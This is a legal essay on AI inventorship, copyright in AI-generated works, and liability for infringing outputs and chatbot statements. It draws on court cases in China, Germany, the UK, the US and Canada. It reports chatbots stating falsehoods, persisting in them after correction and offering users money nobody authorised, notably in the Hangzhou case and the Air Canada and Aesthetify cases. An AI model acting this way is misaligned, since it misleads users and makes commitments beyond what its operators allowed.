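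The European Patent Office (EPO), which is not an EU body, grants patents under the European Patent Convention, a separate treaty that the UK has also joined. Its Legal Board of Appeal held in December 2021 that an inventor must be, in the EPO's words, "a person with legal capacity". The Board relied on the ordinary meaning of "inventor" and on the purpose of naming one, which is mainly to give that person rights and help enforce them. A machine has no rights, so it could not pass any to Thaler. But according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026), a survey by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the Board also held that how an invention came about does not affect whether it is patentable. The obstacle was therefore that the application did not name a person as inventor.

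Thaler then filed a new European application that named him as inventor but added that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously. Examiners refused it because the two statements contradicted each other, and a Board of Appeal dismissed his appeal in February 2026. The Board declined to consider his last request, which named him without mentioning DABUS, because he had filed it too late. The UK's patent office also refused his later attempt to name himself, citing "clear evidence on file" that he had never believed he was the inventor. The High Court upheld that refusal in 2025. An applicant who named himself from the start and did not mention the machine might have got further.

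In 2021 an Australian judge accepted the AI system DABUS as an inventor, reasoning that "inventor", like other nouns for whoever does something, can describe a thing as well as a person. An appeal court overturned his decision in 2022. South Africa granted a patent that names DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office does not examine the substance of applications.

Courts in Germany and Switzerland have treated a person as the inventor of something an AI system helped produce. In June 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that only a human can be named as inventor, but that someone qualifies if their contribution substantially influenced the overall result, even where an AI system helped find the solution. A Swiss court went further in June 2025 and held that Thaler himself was the inventor, because he had trained and used DABUS, recognised that the output was patentable, and applied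 for the patent. The legal scholar Daria Kim, whose criticism WIPO summarises, objects that the German courts insisted on a human name without properly asking whether that person had invented anything. Her objection applies more strongly to the Swiss ruling, since any applicant recognises a promising result and applies for a patent on it.

In China, the patent office rejected DABUS as an inventor, and a review panel upheld the decision in January 2024. The panel reasoned that the purpose of naming an inventor is to settle who holds the rights, so the inventor must be a civil subject and, under patent law, a natural person. Thaler has challenged the decision in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, which does not appear to have ruled. According to ip fray's *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule*, the Supreme People's Court has meanwhile reinforced the requirement, and later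 cases are likely to address how much human contribution is needed.

### Section 9(3)

The UK's copyright statute has a rule for works without a human author, while Thaler found no equivalent for inventions in its patent statute. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It names as author whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Protection lasts 50 years from creation. If the section works as written, Thaler could claim copyright in his picture in the UK while stating that it had no human author, the same statement that defeated his claim in the United States.

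The section does not specify whose arrangements count. Suppose a customer asks the hardware shop's assistant for "a label for a bottle of cleaner" and gets a drawing of a lemon and a bucket. She made too few choices to be its author in the ordinary sense, but she did start the process. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports her claim, since it expects that the prompter will usually be the author when someone uses a general-purpose AI system. The shop can reply that it paid for the assistant and wrote its standing instructions on how labels should look. If the assistant drew a label for every order overnight without anyone asking, the shop would have by far the strongest claim.

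The developer's claim is weaker, because it arranged for the model to exist but decided nothing about this label. It has some support from Nova Productions v Mazooma Games, a 2006 High Court case about the images on the screen of a pool video game. Kitchin, who later gave the DABUS judgment, held that the programmer had made the necessary arrangements and that the player had contributed nothing artistic. But that programmer, unlike the model's developer, had designed the balls, the cue and the rules that produced every image.

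A deeper problem is that section 9(3) covers only original works. Since 1988 the UK has adopted the EU's test of originality, which requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. A work with no human author seems unable to meet it. If the customer's instructions were detailed enough to make the label original, she would be its ordinary author and would not need the section. Otherwise, the label may not qualify for copyright. The UK Government doubts that a court would read the section as having no effect, because Parliament plainly meant it to have one. But it acknowledges that no case explains how a work could be both original and wholly machine-made.

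### The proposal to remove it

In March 2026 the UK Government proposed to remove copyright protection for computer-generated works with no human author, unless evidence emerges that it is worth keeping. Ministers in 1988 wanted people to invest in AI with confidence, and also had weather maps and statistical data in mind. The Government now argues that such works have become cheap to generate and that other rights, such as the database right, cover much of the data. Removal would mainly affect text and images. Sound recordings and films have a separate copyright that needs no human creativity, so a generated song would still be protected as a recording, just as a recording of birdsong is.

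The evidence comes mainly from a consultation that drew 11,520 responses. Fewer than half of the respondents answered the questions on computer-generated works, and in the online survey 78 per cent of those who did opposed keeping the protection. The creative industries supplied most of the responses, many of them based on campaign templates, so the percentage is weak evidence of general opinion. OpenAI's reply is stronger evidence, because the company might have defended the rule but said that it claims no copyright in outputs and would be unaffected by removal. Of the minority who answered a question about their own organisation, 41 per cent expected removal to harm it. The most common written comment on that question was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better.

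The government also found minimal evidence that anyone uses the protection. This is limited evidence of disuse, because UK copyright arises without registration and a business can rely on it for years without telling anyone. Parliament does not appear to have changed the law since the report, so section 9(3) seems to remain in force.

The report's international comparison is incomplete. It mentions a few countries with similar rules, including India and New Zealand, and correctly says that EU legislation has no specific protection for such works, but it omits Ireland, an EU member that does protect them. Section 21 of Ireland's Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000 gives authorship of a computer-generated work to the person who undertakes the necessary arrangements, in almost the same words as the British act. No Irish court appears to have tested it. The rule conflicts more sharply with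 the originality requirement in Ireland than in Britain, because Irish courts must follow the Court of Justice's test, while senior British courts may now depart from it. The report also discusses Li v Liu under computer-generated works, although the Beijing court had found a human author.

### An owner or no owner

The attraction of section 9(3) is that somebody always holds the rights, so a buyer knows whom to pay. Authorship is mainly a benefit, though, and does not ensure that somebody is answerable for the work. A deemed author can stop others from copying the label, but is not liable merely for being its author if it turns out to copy another artist's.

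A deeming rule does encourage honesty. If people lose the rights by admitting that a machine made the work, they have a reason to hide it, and an office that sees only the finished picture will struggle to catch them. Thaler's failed patent applications illustrate the incentive, although the Artificial Inventor Project notes that false statements about inventors can bring criminal penalties in the United States and Canada.

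For pictures and text, the case for leaving such works unowned is still stronger. Copyright is meant to encourage people to create, and people need no encouragement to generate a label in seconds. Removing protection would probably not spare human artists from competing with AI works, though many respondents expected this benefit. The pictures would still exist, and anyone could use them for free.

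Patents are a harder case. The Artificial Inventor Project argues that most of the cost of a new medicine lies in clinical testing, not in the first discovery. A company may therefore need a patent before it pays for trials, whether a person or an AI system found the molecule. Germany's test addresses much of this concern without a rule that deems someone the inventor, because it gives the patent to a person who substantially influenced the result. The test does not settle whether someone who only states a problem and starts the system has done enough to qualify.

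## Infringing pictures and texts produced at a user's request

A generated picture may copy somebody else's work. Suppose the hardware shop's customer asks the assistant for a label showing Ultraman, the silver giant of a Japanese television series, and gets one. The party that copied this protected character may be the customer who named him, the shop or provider whose service delivered the picture, or the developer whose training enabled the model to draw him.

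The choice affects what the character's owner has to prove. Whoever makes the copy infringes copyright directly, and a court can usually order them to stop even if they were neither careless nor aware of copying. Someone who only helps another person copy may be liable for contributory infringement, which generally requires knowledge or fault. Precautions therefore help the provider's case much more if the customer made the copy than if the provider did.

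### Ultraman and Medusa

On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the operator of a website called Tab, which sold subscriptions to an image generator. The operator had not built the generator but accessed it through another company's interface. As *Copyright Implications and Legal Responses to AI Training* (2025) recounts, the company holding the Chinese rights in Ultraman showed that the site produced close likenesses of him and pictures that merged him with Sailor Moon and Doraemon. The court held that the operator had itself reproduced and adapted the character. It also found the operator at fault for having no complaint channel, risk warnings or prominent notices, and awarded damages of 10,000 yuan, about 1,400 US dollars. The operator had to filter keywords to stop users from generating such pictures, but it did not have to remove Ultraman from any training data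 because it had not done any training.

The article objects that the court inferred copying from the likeness alone and did not explain why a company that relays prompts to someone else's model is the one that copies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, say the court's reason was that the system generated the pictures autonomously in response to users. That may be a reason not to blame the user, but it does not explain why the court blamed the website's operator rather than the model's developer.

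The next case, in Hangzhou, concerned a platform that ran Stable Diffusion and let users train LoRA models, small add-ons that teach a general model a particular subject from uploaded pictures. Users trained an add-on on pictures of Ultraman and published it, so anyone on the platform could generate pictures of him. The Hangzhou Internet Court held in September 2024 that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement, and an appeal court agreed on 30 December. According to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, the platform had to delete the pictures and add-ons, take effective steps against new ones and pay 30,000 yuan, a tenth of what the claimant had asked for.

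The platform relied on the safe harbour rule, which protects online services from liability for what users post if they respond properly to complaints. The court decided that the platform should have noticed the infringement without a complaint. YaoWang's *Landmark Ruling On AI-Generated Content And Copyright Infringement In China* (2025) lists the factors against the platform: it was a business, Ultraman was famous, the copying was obvious and likely to spread, and the company could have done more to prevent it. The platform had also shown the pictures on its homepage under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works", according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, so it could not easily claim ignorance.

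A platform with better precautions avoided liability in Shanghai. A user had trained and published add-ons using images of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court held the user directly liable. The damages were 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), an automatically generated summary. Hogan Lovells' *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* explains that the court cleared the platform because it had warned users, handled complaints, promptly removed the add-ons, updated its screening and passed on the owner's notices. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reported in May that a Shanghai appeal court had upheld both parts of the decision. The trial judgment had not been published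 when Li and colleagues wrote, so its reasoning is known mainly from lawyers' summaries.

Ma and colleagues, who are practising lawyers, see a consensus in these cases. On their reading, a platform does not infringe directly when users upload the material, write the prompts and publish the results, because the platform did not supply the infringing material, cannot control the generation and did not intend to collaborate. It need not screen everything in advance, since courts worry that such a duty would stifle the industry. But it must take reasonable care, for example by blocking prompts and filtering keywords. Ma and colleagues add that a platform that profits must take more care.

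"Consensus" is too strong, because the Guangzhou court found direct infringement and no court has overruled it. The cases also differ in their facts. A user who types "Ultraman" relies on the service for the character's entire appearance, whereas the users in Hangzhou and Shanghai supplied the pictures themselves. The Hangzhou claimant also complained only about online distribution, so the court did not have to decide who had made the copies. A Chinese judge could still follow the Guangzhou decision where the user supplied only words.

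The lawyers' account also uses "control" to mean both determining what a generator draws and being able to prevent it from drawing something. A platform that cannot determine what its generator draws may still be able to block pictures of Ultraman with a filter. Determining the picture is a reason to call someone the copier, while being able to block it is a reason to blame someone for another person's copy. Profit strengthens the second reason but doesn't show who did the copying.

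### GEMA v OpenAI

A German court has attributed the copying to the company that trained and ran the model. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. With web search turned off, its lawyers had asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of" a named song. The answers contained recognisable passages, often followed by invented ones. For example, ChatGPT reproduced the chorus of "36 Grad" word for word, then made up the first verse.

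The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that the answers were further copies. The judges decided who had made the copies in the answers by asking who had control over the act, a test that German criminal law uses to separate a main offender from an accessory. OpenAI had control because it chose the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, while the users' questions supplied none of the words. A user does not become the copier merely by triggering a copy with a prompt.

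OpenAI compared itself to online services that record radio broadcasts at a customer's request, where German law may treat the customer as the maker of the recording. The court answered that OpenAI's models are not recording devices. The distinction is sound because a recorder captures whatever the customer selects, whereas OpenAI had built models that could produce the lyrics in answer to a question. Control may pass to a user who provokes the output. The court did not need to say when that happens, but pasting in a whole verse and asking for it back would be an obvious example. Some of GEMA's queries went through custom chatbots that its lawyers had instructed to act as experts able to reproduce all lyrics correctly. Those instructions came closer to provoking the output than a plain question would, although they supplied none of the lyrics.

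German law permits quotation for purposes such as supporting an argument, and it permits pastiche, which engages artistically with an earlier work. The court took the unusual view that a model can do neither, partly because it has no personality to express. OpenAI therefore lost defences that depend on a purpose because its software could not have one, but the company's own control was enough for infringement. The judges noted that OpenAI had known about memorisation since at least 2021, but its liability for direct copying did not depend on that knowledge.

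OpenAI's appeal was pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in April 2026, according to the law professor Förster (2026), and no decision appears to have followed. On 31 July 2026, the regional court that had ruled against OpenAI ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", with no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" 176 times and the one for "Mambo No. 5" four times. By its own account, GEMA then chose the outputs that showed the infringement most strikingly.

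In LG München I (2026), the court held that repeating an identical prompt does not steer the result, but that changing it step by step to direct the output might. It would also have found Suno's conduct to be direct infringement under American law. Suno fairly argued that 176 attempts are unlike ordinary use, but the number of attempts shows how often the model reproduces a song, and it would be odd if that frequency determined who made the copy.

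The Court of Justice may soon settle the question for the whole EU. In a case between the press publisher Like Company and Google, a Hungarian court has asked it whether a chatbot's provider makes the copy when the chatbot follows a user's instruction, according to the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). The court has not yet ruled, but on 3 November 2026 the Advocate General, whose advice does not bind it, concluded that chatbots reusing press articles in real time may infringe publishers' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

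### Getty Images v Stability AI

No English court has ruled on who makes an infringing output. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, alleging among other things that the model generated copies of its pictures. Getty dropped this claim during the trial in 2025, after Stability had blocked the prompts in question, so the court did not rule on it. Getty also dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom.

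Getty was left arguing that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this on 4 November 2025 because the model does not store the photographs. Getty has permission to appeal on this point. A week later the Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained lyrics, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the two rulings as a sharp contrast. The difference may come partly from the works. The words of a popular song appear identically on many websites, and a model trained on them often enough can reproduce them exactly, while models retain less of most photographs.

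*Copyright Implications and Legal Responses to AI Training* cites an experiment that supports the English result. Among 175 million generated images, researchers found only 109 that nearly duplicated a training picture. This finding has little bearing on Ultraman, because a character's owner can object to pictures of the character in any pose, so a model can infringe without having memorised any particular picture.

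The judge did have to choose between user and provider on Getty's trade mark claim. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had sometimes put Getty's watermarks on generated pictures. Stability blamed users, whose prompts had produced the pictures. The judge held Stability responsible because it controlled the training data, and found infringement in a small number of cases. Trade mark infringement, unlike copyright infringement, depends on who used the sign in the course of business, but her reason resembles the one the Munich judges gave.

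### Volitional conduct

American law may help providers more, because direct infringement requires "volitional conduct", meaning an act that causes the copy, whether or not the person wished to infringe. A federal court in California introduced the idea in 1995, when it held that an internet service had not itself copied the infringing messages that its computers passed on automatically. In 2008 an appeal court in New York applied it to Cablevision, a cable company whose customers could record programmes on its machines. The court held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy, much as a customer does at a shop's photocopier.

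On this reasoning, a person who types "Darth Vader" into an image generator counts as the one who pressed the button. Justice Antonin Scalia suggested a limit in a 2014 Supreme Court dissent. He wrote that a video-on-demand service responds automatically to its customers, as a photocopier does, but differs because it chooses the content. Image generators fall somewhere between the two, since the user picks the subject and the developer picks the training pictures, but nobody chooses the particular image.

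Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 and framed their complaint around this distinction. They called the service a vending machine for unauthorised copies. The comparison implies that Midjourney supplies the copies, even though users request them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, Midjourney answered that it creates pictures from scratch to meet users' prompts and cannot police tens of millions of users.

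In case that answer succeeds, the studios also argue that Midjourney is liable for what its subscribers copy. The earlier objection to vicarious liability for AI systems does not apply here, because a subscriber can be the required second wrongdoer. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the studios claim that Midjourney could keep their works out of its training data and control what subscribers ask for. In their complaint, which Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* summarises, the studios add that comparable services have copyright filters. They also say that Midjourney's revenue, 300 million dollars in 2024, comes from subscriptions that access to their characters helps to sell.

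The Supreme Court weakened this fallback in March 2026, when it narrowed the contributory liability of internet providers in Cox v. Sony. Midjourney then asked the judge to reject the contributory claim, arguing that nothing showed it had encouraged infringement, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026). The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* (Law360). The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion. The parties were still exchanging evidence in the autumn, and on 29 September a magistrate judge approved the procedure for handing over Midjourney's training data, according to *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (PayAuthors, 2026).

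If Midjourney is right about Cox, the question of who made the copy matters more in the United States than in China. A careless Chinese platform is liable for its users' copying, as in the Hangzhou case. An American provider whose users count as the copiers might escape contributory liability however poor its filters were, unless it encouraged the copying. The studios would then have to show that Midjourney copied directly, or that it could have stopped its subscribers and profited from not doing so.

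The studios have made more progress against MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney, Enterprises, Inc. v. MiniMax* (2026) notes that the outputs included character details that the prompts had not mentioned, which is evidence that the user did not choose the content. MiniMax had marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". According to the law firm Offit Kurman, MiniMax's promotional material featured the studios' characters, and the company sponsored tutorials on generating them. On 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). At this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are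 true, so he has not decided whether MiniMax copied anything.

Users can also be sued. Alcon Entertainment, which owns rights in the film *Blade Runner 2049*, alleges that Tesla asked to use imagery from it at a promotional event, was turned down, and then made a similar picture with an AI generator. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) reports that a judge let the direct claim against Tesla and Elon Musk proceed. If Alcon's allegation is true, it would be hard to argue that the users left the choice of content to the software.

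### Credit without blame, and blame without credit

Zhang Jinping warned that a user credited as a picture's author would also have to answer for what it copies. But a user can be responsible for copying without being an author, as the Medusa case shows. The court blamed the user but held that the user had contributed too little creativity for the add-on or the pictures to be protected works. These findings are consistent because copying takes no originality, just as photocopying a page doesn't make someone its author. Because the user had contributed so little creativity, the court also found no infringement of the right of adaptation. This is hard to reconcile with the Guangzhou ruling, where the court found an adaptation without identifying anyone who had made creative choices.

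The opposite combination is more awkward. In Li v Liu the Beijing court treated the model as Li's tool and credited him with the whole picture. If the young woman's face had closely reproduced a photograph in the training data, then by Zhang's reasoning Li made that copy too, although he had never seen the photograph. The Guangzhou approach would make the service provider the copier. A Chinese court that followed both rulings would credit the user with the entire picture and blame the provider for the copied part. Policy reasons, such as the provider's ability to install a filter, may support that result, but the court could not justify it with a single account of who made the picture.

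The Munich courts are more consistent. In the logo case and in GEMA's cases, the judges asked whether the prompts had determined the content, and each time they found that the system had. On that approach, a user whose detailed prompts did determine a picture could be both its author and liable for what it copied. A user who pastes in a protected text and asks for it back could still be liable but would not be its author, because that user determined the output without creating any of it.

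In the United States, the government argued in Jason Allen's suit that he was not the author of his picture, citing Midjourney's statement that it randomises whatever a prompt leaves out. The studios suing Midjourney there can cite the same statement to argue that the company chooses the content. Midjourney's defence, that it serves its users' prompts, is closer to Allen's account of his work. A court could still reject Allen's claim and accept Midjourney's defence, since a two-word prompt may cause a copy of Darth Vader without expressing anything original.

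Courts also have less reason to find that nobody made a copy than to find that nobody authored a work, because if nobody made the copy, the character's owner has no one to sue. The user and the provider can both be liable for the same copy. Part of the Medusa claim sought to hold both liable, and it failed against the platform only because the platform had been careful.

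## The chatbot that promised compensation

Courts ask who made the copy when an AI system copies a protected work, but when it generates a promise or a falsehood, they have to decide whether anyone made the statement at all. A Chinese user raised this second question about both a promise and a falsehood after a quarrel with a chatbot.

On 29 June 2025 the user, a man surnamed Liang, asked the app about applying to a university. He had registered in March and accepted the user agreement. According to the fullest account of the dispute, the newspaper report *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (浙江法治报, 2026), the app gave him inaccurate information about a campus and kept affirming that the campus existed after he objected. It then generated a proposal to settle the argument, under which he would receive 100,000 yuan (about 14,400 US dollars) if the information was wrong. After Liang pasted in the university's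 official admissions information, the app generated an admission of error and advice to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

He sued the company that had developed the model and ran the app. He asked for 9,999 yuan instead of 100,000, perhaps because Chinese courts charge only 50 yuan to file a claim of up to 10,000. The court dismissed the case.

Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the judgment to January 2026. But CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates it to December 2025 and cites a court post of 29 December announcing that the judgment had already taken effect. Parties normally have 15 days to appeal, and neither did, so the court probably ruled by the middle of December.

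The court had not published the judgment by February 2026, so outsiders know it from that post, press reports and lawyers' summaries. It is also only a trial court's ruling.

### Whose promise it was

Liang argued that the company had promised to pay him. Under Chinese law, the promise would bind the company only if it was the company's declaration of intent. The court held that the software could not make such a declaration for itself, because it is not a civil subject, and then gave four reasons why the promise was not the company's either.

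The software could not be the company's messenger, agent or representative, because in Chinese civil law all three must be persons. A messenger delivers a declaration that someone else has made, an agent makes one in another person's name, and a representative acts as the company itself. The company had also not used the model to make or convey a decision of its own. Social attitudes and commercial custom did not yet give a user reasonable grounds to rely on a promise that software had generated at random. There was also no evidence that the company had ever indicated that the app's output would bind it.

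Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the ruling in the same newspaper, thinks the underlying question is whether AI is a civil subject. The answer determines whether the software could make a promise for itself, but not whether the company made one through it. An online checkout is not a civil subject either, yet it binds the shop, because under China's E-Commerce Law a contract made through an automated system has legal effect against the business that uses the system. But the shop chose its prices in advance, whereas nobody at Liang's company had decided to pay for wrong answers. The other three reasons therefore matter more, and they depend on the facts. A company that advertised a reward for every error, or gave a refund bot authority to settle complaints, would struggle to rely on those reasons.

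In a 2012 case about an online flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a declaration sent by a computer system comes from the person who uses the system to communicate, and that it means whatever a human recipient could fairly take it to mean. On that approach the chatbot's promise could be the company's, but Liang would have to show that a sensible user would have understood it as a real offer of money.

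Liang would probably have lost sooner in England or the United States. Courts there generally enforce an informal promise only if the other party gave something in return, and he gave nothing. The use of a machine would not by itself have protected the company. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner made its offer to drivers by holding out an automatic ticket machine as ready to take their money. But English law does not let a customer hold a business to an offer that he knows is a mistake. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms, which 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) dates to 7 July 2026, does not help with the promise because it leaves out the formation of contracts by AI.

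The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every American state except New York, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does, and provides that such a program and a human being can form a contract. Despite the name, the program is not an agent in the legal sense of a person who acts for another. The drafters' commentary calls it a tool and holds whoever uses it responsible for the results. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, likewise describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and even an unanticipated malfunction does not change this.

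Taken literally, the American rule is harder on companies than the Hangzhou ruling, since a company could not avoid liability by pointing out that the output was random. But the rule attributes a program's actions to whoever uses it, and here both the company and Liang were using it. The rule suits a program that a business runs to deal with its customers much better than one that people prompt for their own purposes.

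### A service judged by fault

Liang also argued that the false answer had wronged him because it made him miss the chance to apply and put him to the trouble of checking and suing. Before considering this claim, the court had to choose between ordinary fault-based liability and the strict liability that applies to defective products.

The court chose fault liability over strict liability for four reasons. First, China's regulations on generative AI classify such an app as a service, and the court did not consider it a product because it has no specific use and inspectors have no workable quality standard to apply. Second, wrong information is not usually highly dangerous in the Civil Code's sense. Third, the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the app generates. Fourth, strict liability might overburden providers and hold back the industry.

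Inspection is difficult because nobody can write down the correct answer to every question in advance. Lack of control is a weaker reason to spare the company, because strict liability exists largely for harm that a careful manufacturer could not have prevented. The last reason is industrial policy. A senior judge of the court defended it in the newspaper, warning that strict liability at this stage could discourage innovation. By contrast, the European Union counts software as a product, but its directive covers injuries and damage to property or data, not a missed application.

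Liang claimed a purely financial loss, not harm to his property or reputation, so the court held that the company had acted unlawfully only if it had also breached a duty of care. The court described three such duties, which it treated as adjustable because the technology and its uses are changing quickly.

Providers' strictest duty is to rigorously review toxic, harmful or illegal content. Cheng reads this as a duty to achieve a result, meaning that a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates something the law forbids.

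Providers must also warn users prominently that the output may be wrong. When major interests are at stake, they must warn users directly at the time.

To improve accuracy, a provider has to take the technical measures usual in the industry. CTILS explains that the regulations require providers to improve accuracy but not to guarantee it, and that nobody could check every answer to the unpredictable questions a general chatbot receives. The court would require providers of health care, counselling or emotional companionship services to meet higher technical requirements and take special steps to protect users.

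The court found that the company had done enough. The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers, and it had completed the security filings that the state requires.

One weakness of a standard based on industry practice is that no company counts as careless if every company's model invents campuses at about the same rate. A stricter court might also have required a warning beside that answer, since the choice of a university is arguably a major interest.

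Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless, because he offered no evidence that he had missed an application, and the court found that the false information had not substantially affected his decisions. The outcome therefore did not depend solely on the court's account of the company's duties. A claim involving a real loss would be a harder test of that account.

### A company's own chatbot

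Lawyers who discuss this problem outside China often begin with a Canadian case, Moffatt v. Air Canada. In late 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The answer indicated that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. He did so, but the airline refused because its rules did not allow retrospective claims. Pinsent Masons notes that Air Canada admitted the answer was "misleading" but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct rules. According to Best Lawyers, the airline also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants or representatives".

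In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found for Moffatt. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Moffatt and Liang both had to show carelessness, but only Moffatt won. He had spent money because of what he read. Air Canada also knew its own refund rules and could have checked what its chatbot told customers about them, whereas the Hangzhou company's app was answering questions about universities the company did not run.

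That distinction fits the campus error better than the promise of compensation. The promise concerned the company's own policy on paying for errors, just as the refund concerned Air Canada's own policy. The company could have set its app not to offer users money. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that an AI had made such an offer before, promising a Chinese security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and proposing a date for signing. The better argument against Liang is that he had no reason to believe the promise, which came in the middle of a quarrel and offered a large sum for a small mistake. He would have had a much stronger case for relying on the app's reply if he had asked about the price of its subscription, because the general chatbot would have been working as the company's customer service.

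Germany's leading case concerns Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments and had a chatbot on its website to answer questions and take bookings. In April 2025 the chatbot described the company's two managing directors, doctors known on television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed specialist training. A consumer association sued for misleading advertising, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm found against the company on 12 May 2026.

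Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, with no human deciding its answers, and that an outside firm had trained it only on accurate text from the website. The court replied that a company can act through technical means. It relied on an earlier ruling about software that assembled contracts from customers' answers, also without a human decision in each case. Aesthetify had decided to put the chatbot on its site and could control it. After the complaint, a new instruction and a keyword filter stopped the false answers. The court therefore did not regard the chatbot as a third party whose wrongdoing the company had merely failed to prevent.

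The Hamm and Hangzhou judges disagree sharply about how much people trust chatbots. Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. The Hamm judges replied that many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. They cited no survey, and the Hangzhou court's contrary view seems to rest on no better evidence. But the Hamm judges also made the good argument that a clinic would hardly have installed the chatbot if it expected patients to distrust it. They left open whether a company is liable for replies that a user provokes with leading questions.

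DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as signs that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. That overstates the Canadian case, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless. The description fits Hamm better, because the consumer association wanted an order to stop the statements, and German law grants such orders without proof of fault. However, the Hamm judges added that Aesthetify should have foreseen the question and prevented the false answer before launch. They allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which does not appear to have ruled.

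English courts have not decided whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) points out. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests one reason is that such claims may be impractical to litigate. Moffatt's claim, for example, was worth a few hundred dollars. Without a decision to follow, the Taskforce reasons from general principles. It rules out vicarious liability for the software's own mistakes, so a claimant has to show that the statement is legally attributable to someone.

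A business is likely to be the speaker if it presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a business may represent the facilities on its website, including a chatbot, as authorised. For negligence, the Taskforce would consider careless decisions in design, testing and deployment as well as the output. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the developer of the underlying model is unlikely to be making a statement to users. A provider is also less likely to be the speaker if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says it has not reviewed it, although it may still imply something about how it tested the tool.

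Under these principles Air Canada would probably have lost in England too. Liang's claim would probably have failed, because the app he used carried prominent warnings and he suffered no loss. Disclaimers ought to count for less on a company's own site, because a warning that the answers may be wrong is hard to reconcile with an invitation to use the chatbot instead of phoning the staff.

Fraud is harder to prove. According to Slaughter and May, a person would be liable in deceit only if they knew enough about what the chatbot would say and intended people to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true. A business that ignored repeated complaints about a profitable falsehood might meet that test.

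### The vendor as agent

No American court appeared to have decided a case like Moffatt's by June 2026, according to DLA Piper. In California, at least, a company could not use Aesthetify's defence, because a 2025 statute, AB 316, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault.

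When a business rents its software from a vendor, an American court may also treat the vendor as the business's agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers' sites that used Workday's software, and every employer rejected him. He sued Workday for discrimination. Workday replied that it was not the employer, but federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on that basis.

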